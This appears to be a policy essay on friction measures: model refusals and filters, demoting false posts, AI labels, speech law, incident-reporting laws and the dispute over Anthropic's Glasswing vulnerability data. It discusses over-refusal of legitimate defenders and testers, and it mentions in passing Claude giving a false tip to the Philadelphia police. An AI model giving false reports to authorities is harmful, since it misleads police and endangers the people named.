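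Open-weight models limit the harm to people who are wrongly refused, because those people can use them instead. Attackers can use them too, so wherever an open-weight model reduces the harm of refusing a defender, it probably also makes the refusal less useful.

#### Demoting true posts

A detector can be quite accurate and still demote more true posts than false ones, because most posts are true. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are false, and a detector flags and demotes 90 of them along with 1% of the true ones. It will demote 99 true posts (0.01 × 9,900), so 52% of the 189 posts it demotes will be true.

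Real error rates are hard to find. In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten posts it removed may have been mistakes. That figure covers removals rather than demotions, and Meta was arguing for looser rules at the time. Facebook also seems to have removed some legitimate posts along with vaccine misinformation.

#### Who decides

Friction gives power to whoever controls the restriction. Glasswing's partners, for example, needed Anthropic's permission to talk about what they had found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its rules in May to let partners share findings with regulators and the public.

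Governments can use the same controls. In June, the US government reacted to the Amazon researchers' finding by ordering that foreign nationals be barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order shut out everyone because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes security experts' objections. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it became unavailable.

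Curl and Rozenshtein note that encouraging open-weight models would spread this power more widely but also make it harder to limit attackers or enforce rules. A developer can reduce the problem without releasing its weights by publishing its criteria for access and letting applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

### What disclosure costs

Adding an AI label takes a creator a few seconds, but labelled posts may attract less engagement, and viewers may doubt them even when they are true. A competitor who leaves the label off avoids both problems unless the platform notices. Better detection would therefore help honest creators as well as viewers.

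Companies face larger costs because they have to build and maintain the systems that mark and detect AI content. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers usually pass the cost of preventive rules on to consumers. A fair comparison also has to count the costs of not having such rules, which fall first on victims, who may not be able to afford a lawyer.

Disclosure also makes work for the people who receive it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in making a rival source look bad. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)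 describes a similar case in May, when curl's lead developer spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed flaws and was left with a single minor flaw.

Since late October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because it was receiving too many private ones from all sources. Attackers can now read about these flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

### Labels and limits under US speech law

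The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies. Meta can label or demote posts as it likes, but courts may strike down a law that forces it to do so.

Courts are most tolerant of compelled labels in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a government can require advertisers to state plain, uncontroversial facts if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that compel other kinds of speech, and of laws that restrict political speech based on its content.

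California's 2024 law on election deepfakes banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content, and exempted parody only if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video using an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked nearly all of the law but left in place a narrower rule that required spoken disclosures in audio-only content. The label for videos had to be as large as the largest text in the video, and in Kohls's case it would have filled the screen.

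In January 2026 another federal court blocked Hawaii's election deepfake law. Curl and Rozenshtein explain that the courts in both states thought the laws were broad enough to discourage protected speech such as parody and satire.

The California decision leaves lawmakers with a trade-off. People tend to overlook small labels and notice full-page warnings, but a prominent label is more likely to obscure the speaker's message. A short, readable notice has a better chance in court but probably affects viewers less.

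Frischmann and Benesch think friction can avoid much of this trouble. Governments can regulate the time, place and manner of speech, for example by banning loudspeakers at night. Such a rule must not depend on what people say, must serve an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary, and must leave people other good ways to communicate. Frischmann and Benesch argue that lawmakers could write rules for friction in digital design on the same principle. A cap on how many groups can receive a forwarded message might qualify, since it applies whatever the message says.

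This argument works for caps and delays, but not for a law ordering platforms to demote false posts, because that law depends on what the posts say. Even a neutral rule could fail in court if it dictates how a platform ranks its feed. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment can protect. Neutral friction may also do less good, because it holds back true posts along with false ones.

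EU law gives legislators more room because it allows restrictions on expression that are proportionate to a legitimate aim. The AI Act requires labels on many deepfakes, but for satire and art it requires only a notice that doesn't spoil the work. The Digital Services Act largely lets platforms choose between labels, demotion and other measures, as long as their choice is reasonable, proportionate and effective.

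### Friction that outsiders can't see

Anyone can check whether a post has a label. Demotion is much harder to detect, because a user whose post gets few views can't tell whether the platform demoted it or people weren't interested. Outsiders need disclosure from the platform to judge whether demotion works.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that restrict a post's visibility to give the user a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must set out the facts and the rule behind the decision, disclose whether it used automated tools, and explain how to challenge the decision. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that X had broken this duty by hiding a user's account from search results without a proper explanation.

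Platforms also send these statements to a public EU database, but it reveals little about AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to filter the database for labelling decisions. Only Instagram and X seemed to use its tag for synthetic media, and only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown. Instagram used the tag on 9.31% of its statements between January 2025 and September 2026, and 99.97% of the tagged decisions removed or demoted the content.

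Instagram applied a lot of friction, but the figures don't show whether it was right to demote these posts. The database leaves out the posts themselves, so researchers can't check whether a demoted video was a harmful fake. They would need a random sample of demoted posts, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, to estimate how often Instagram wrongly demotes posts.

The Act also gives researchers a right to some platform data. But the platforms' research tools omit AI labels, so Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts through ordinary accounts instead. Researchers can count labels this way, but they can't tell whether a platform has demoted a post. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

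In the United States, free speech law can block this kind of disclosure too. California passed a law that required large platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to speak about controversial subjects. The state then settled with X and stopped enforcing that requirement.

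Restrictions on AI models are easier to notice, at least for the person refused. Anthropic tells users when a filter sends their request to a weaker model. But outside testers couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or diverted some of their prompts. Anthropic can also change the filters at any time, so even a good test can soon go out of date. Neither the refusals nor the test scores show how many attackers the filters stopped.

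### Reporting safety incidents

Newer laws require AI developers to tell governments about serious failures.

| Law | What companies report | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Removals, demotions and other restrictions | The affected user and an EU database | Individual decisions, without the posts |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The state's emergency services office | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
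| EU AI Act | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No automatic publication of reports |

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Curl and Rozenshtein think the two laws are starting to work as a national standard. Both laws apply only to the largest developers, so they put little burden on smaller firms but can't reveal much about them.

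It is too early to say whether the reports prevent harm. California's first public summary is not due until January 2027, and the EU's reports are mostly confidential. So far, the public has learned more from what companies chose to publish, such as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in.

The definitions may also leave gaps. SB 53 focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody, and it almost certainly would not cover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A broader duty to notify the people affected would be useful in such cases, because the police could have acted on a prompt warning even if no regulator needed one.

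### Schneier's objection to the Glasswing data

The case for friction is hard to check when the evidence could itself be dangerous, as with Project Glasswing. If outsiders can't examine the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, they have to take much of the argument for restricting the model on trust.

Bruce Schneier called the project a public relations exercise when it began. On 8 June, after Anthropic's first progress report, he wrote that Mythos was finding many flaws, some dangerous, but that almost none had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was just asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

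Anthropic's main defence, which it had already given in that report, was that it couldn't yet describe its partners' findings in full without putting users at risk. It promised much more detail once people had installed the patches. The risk to users is a good reason to withhold technical details.

Anthropic attributed the low number of patches to overloaded maintainers, patches it had missed, and the many flaws still within the 90-day period before publication. The last explanation is now weaker, because by November that period had long ended for every flaw reported by May, and most of those flaws still had no known patch. Overloaded maintainers are now the more convincing explanation, which doesn't suggest wrongdoing.

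Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims for themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, ran Mythos Preview through two simulated attacks of its own and found that it was the first model to complete both. This shows that outsiders can measure a model's abilities without seeing any secret vulnerabilities, though it doesn't settle whether Mythos is better at finding flaws.

The hashes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings allow another partial check. They are better evidence of what Anthropic found than of when it found it because, according to its dashboard, the listed date comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A hash also can't show whether a flaw is serious, or even real.

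Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy sets a time limit on keeping a vulnerability secret. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline passes. A platform that secretly demotes a post has no comparable deadline for revealing it, except under laws like the Digital Services Act.

Outsiders have read these public figures very differently. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings and called the result damning. KIberblick traced the 217 to the flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which it knows of a patch. VulnCheck also compared fixes with all findings, most of which maintainers had never received. The 629 patched flaws are 12% of the 5,087 reported, which is still poor but about 20 times the rate from VulnCheck's figures.

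VulnCheck's doubts about accuracy are better founded. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it excludes findings that outside firms haven't reviewed. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time.

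Schneier is right that Anthropic shouldn't be the only judge of its own results, but it is also right not to publish instructions for attacking unpatched software. An independent reviewer could address both concerns. The security firms that check the findings already see the secret details, but they work for Anthropic. A government body such as CAISI could examine a random sample of the 31,590 findings that those firms haven't reviewed, then publish how many are real, how many are serious, and how many can also be found by other models.
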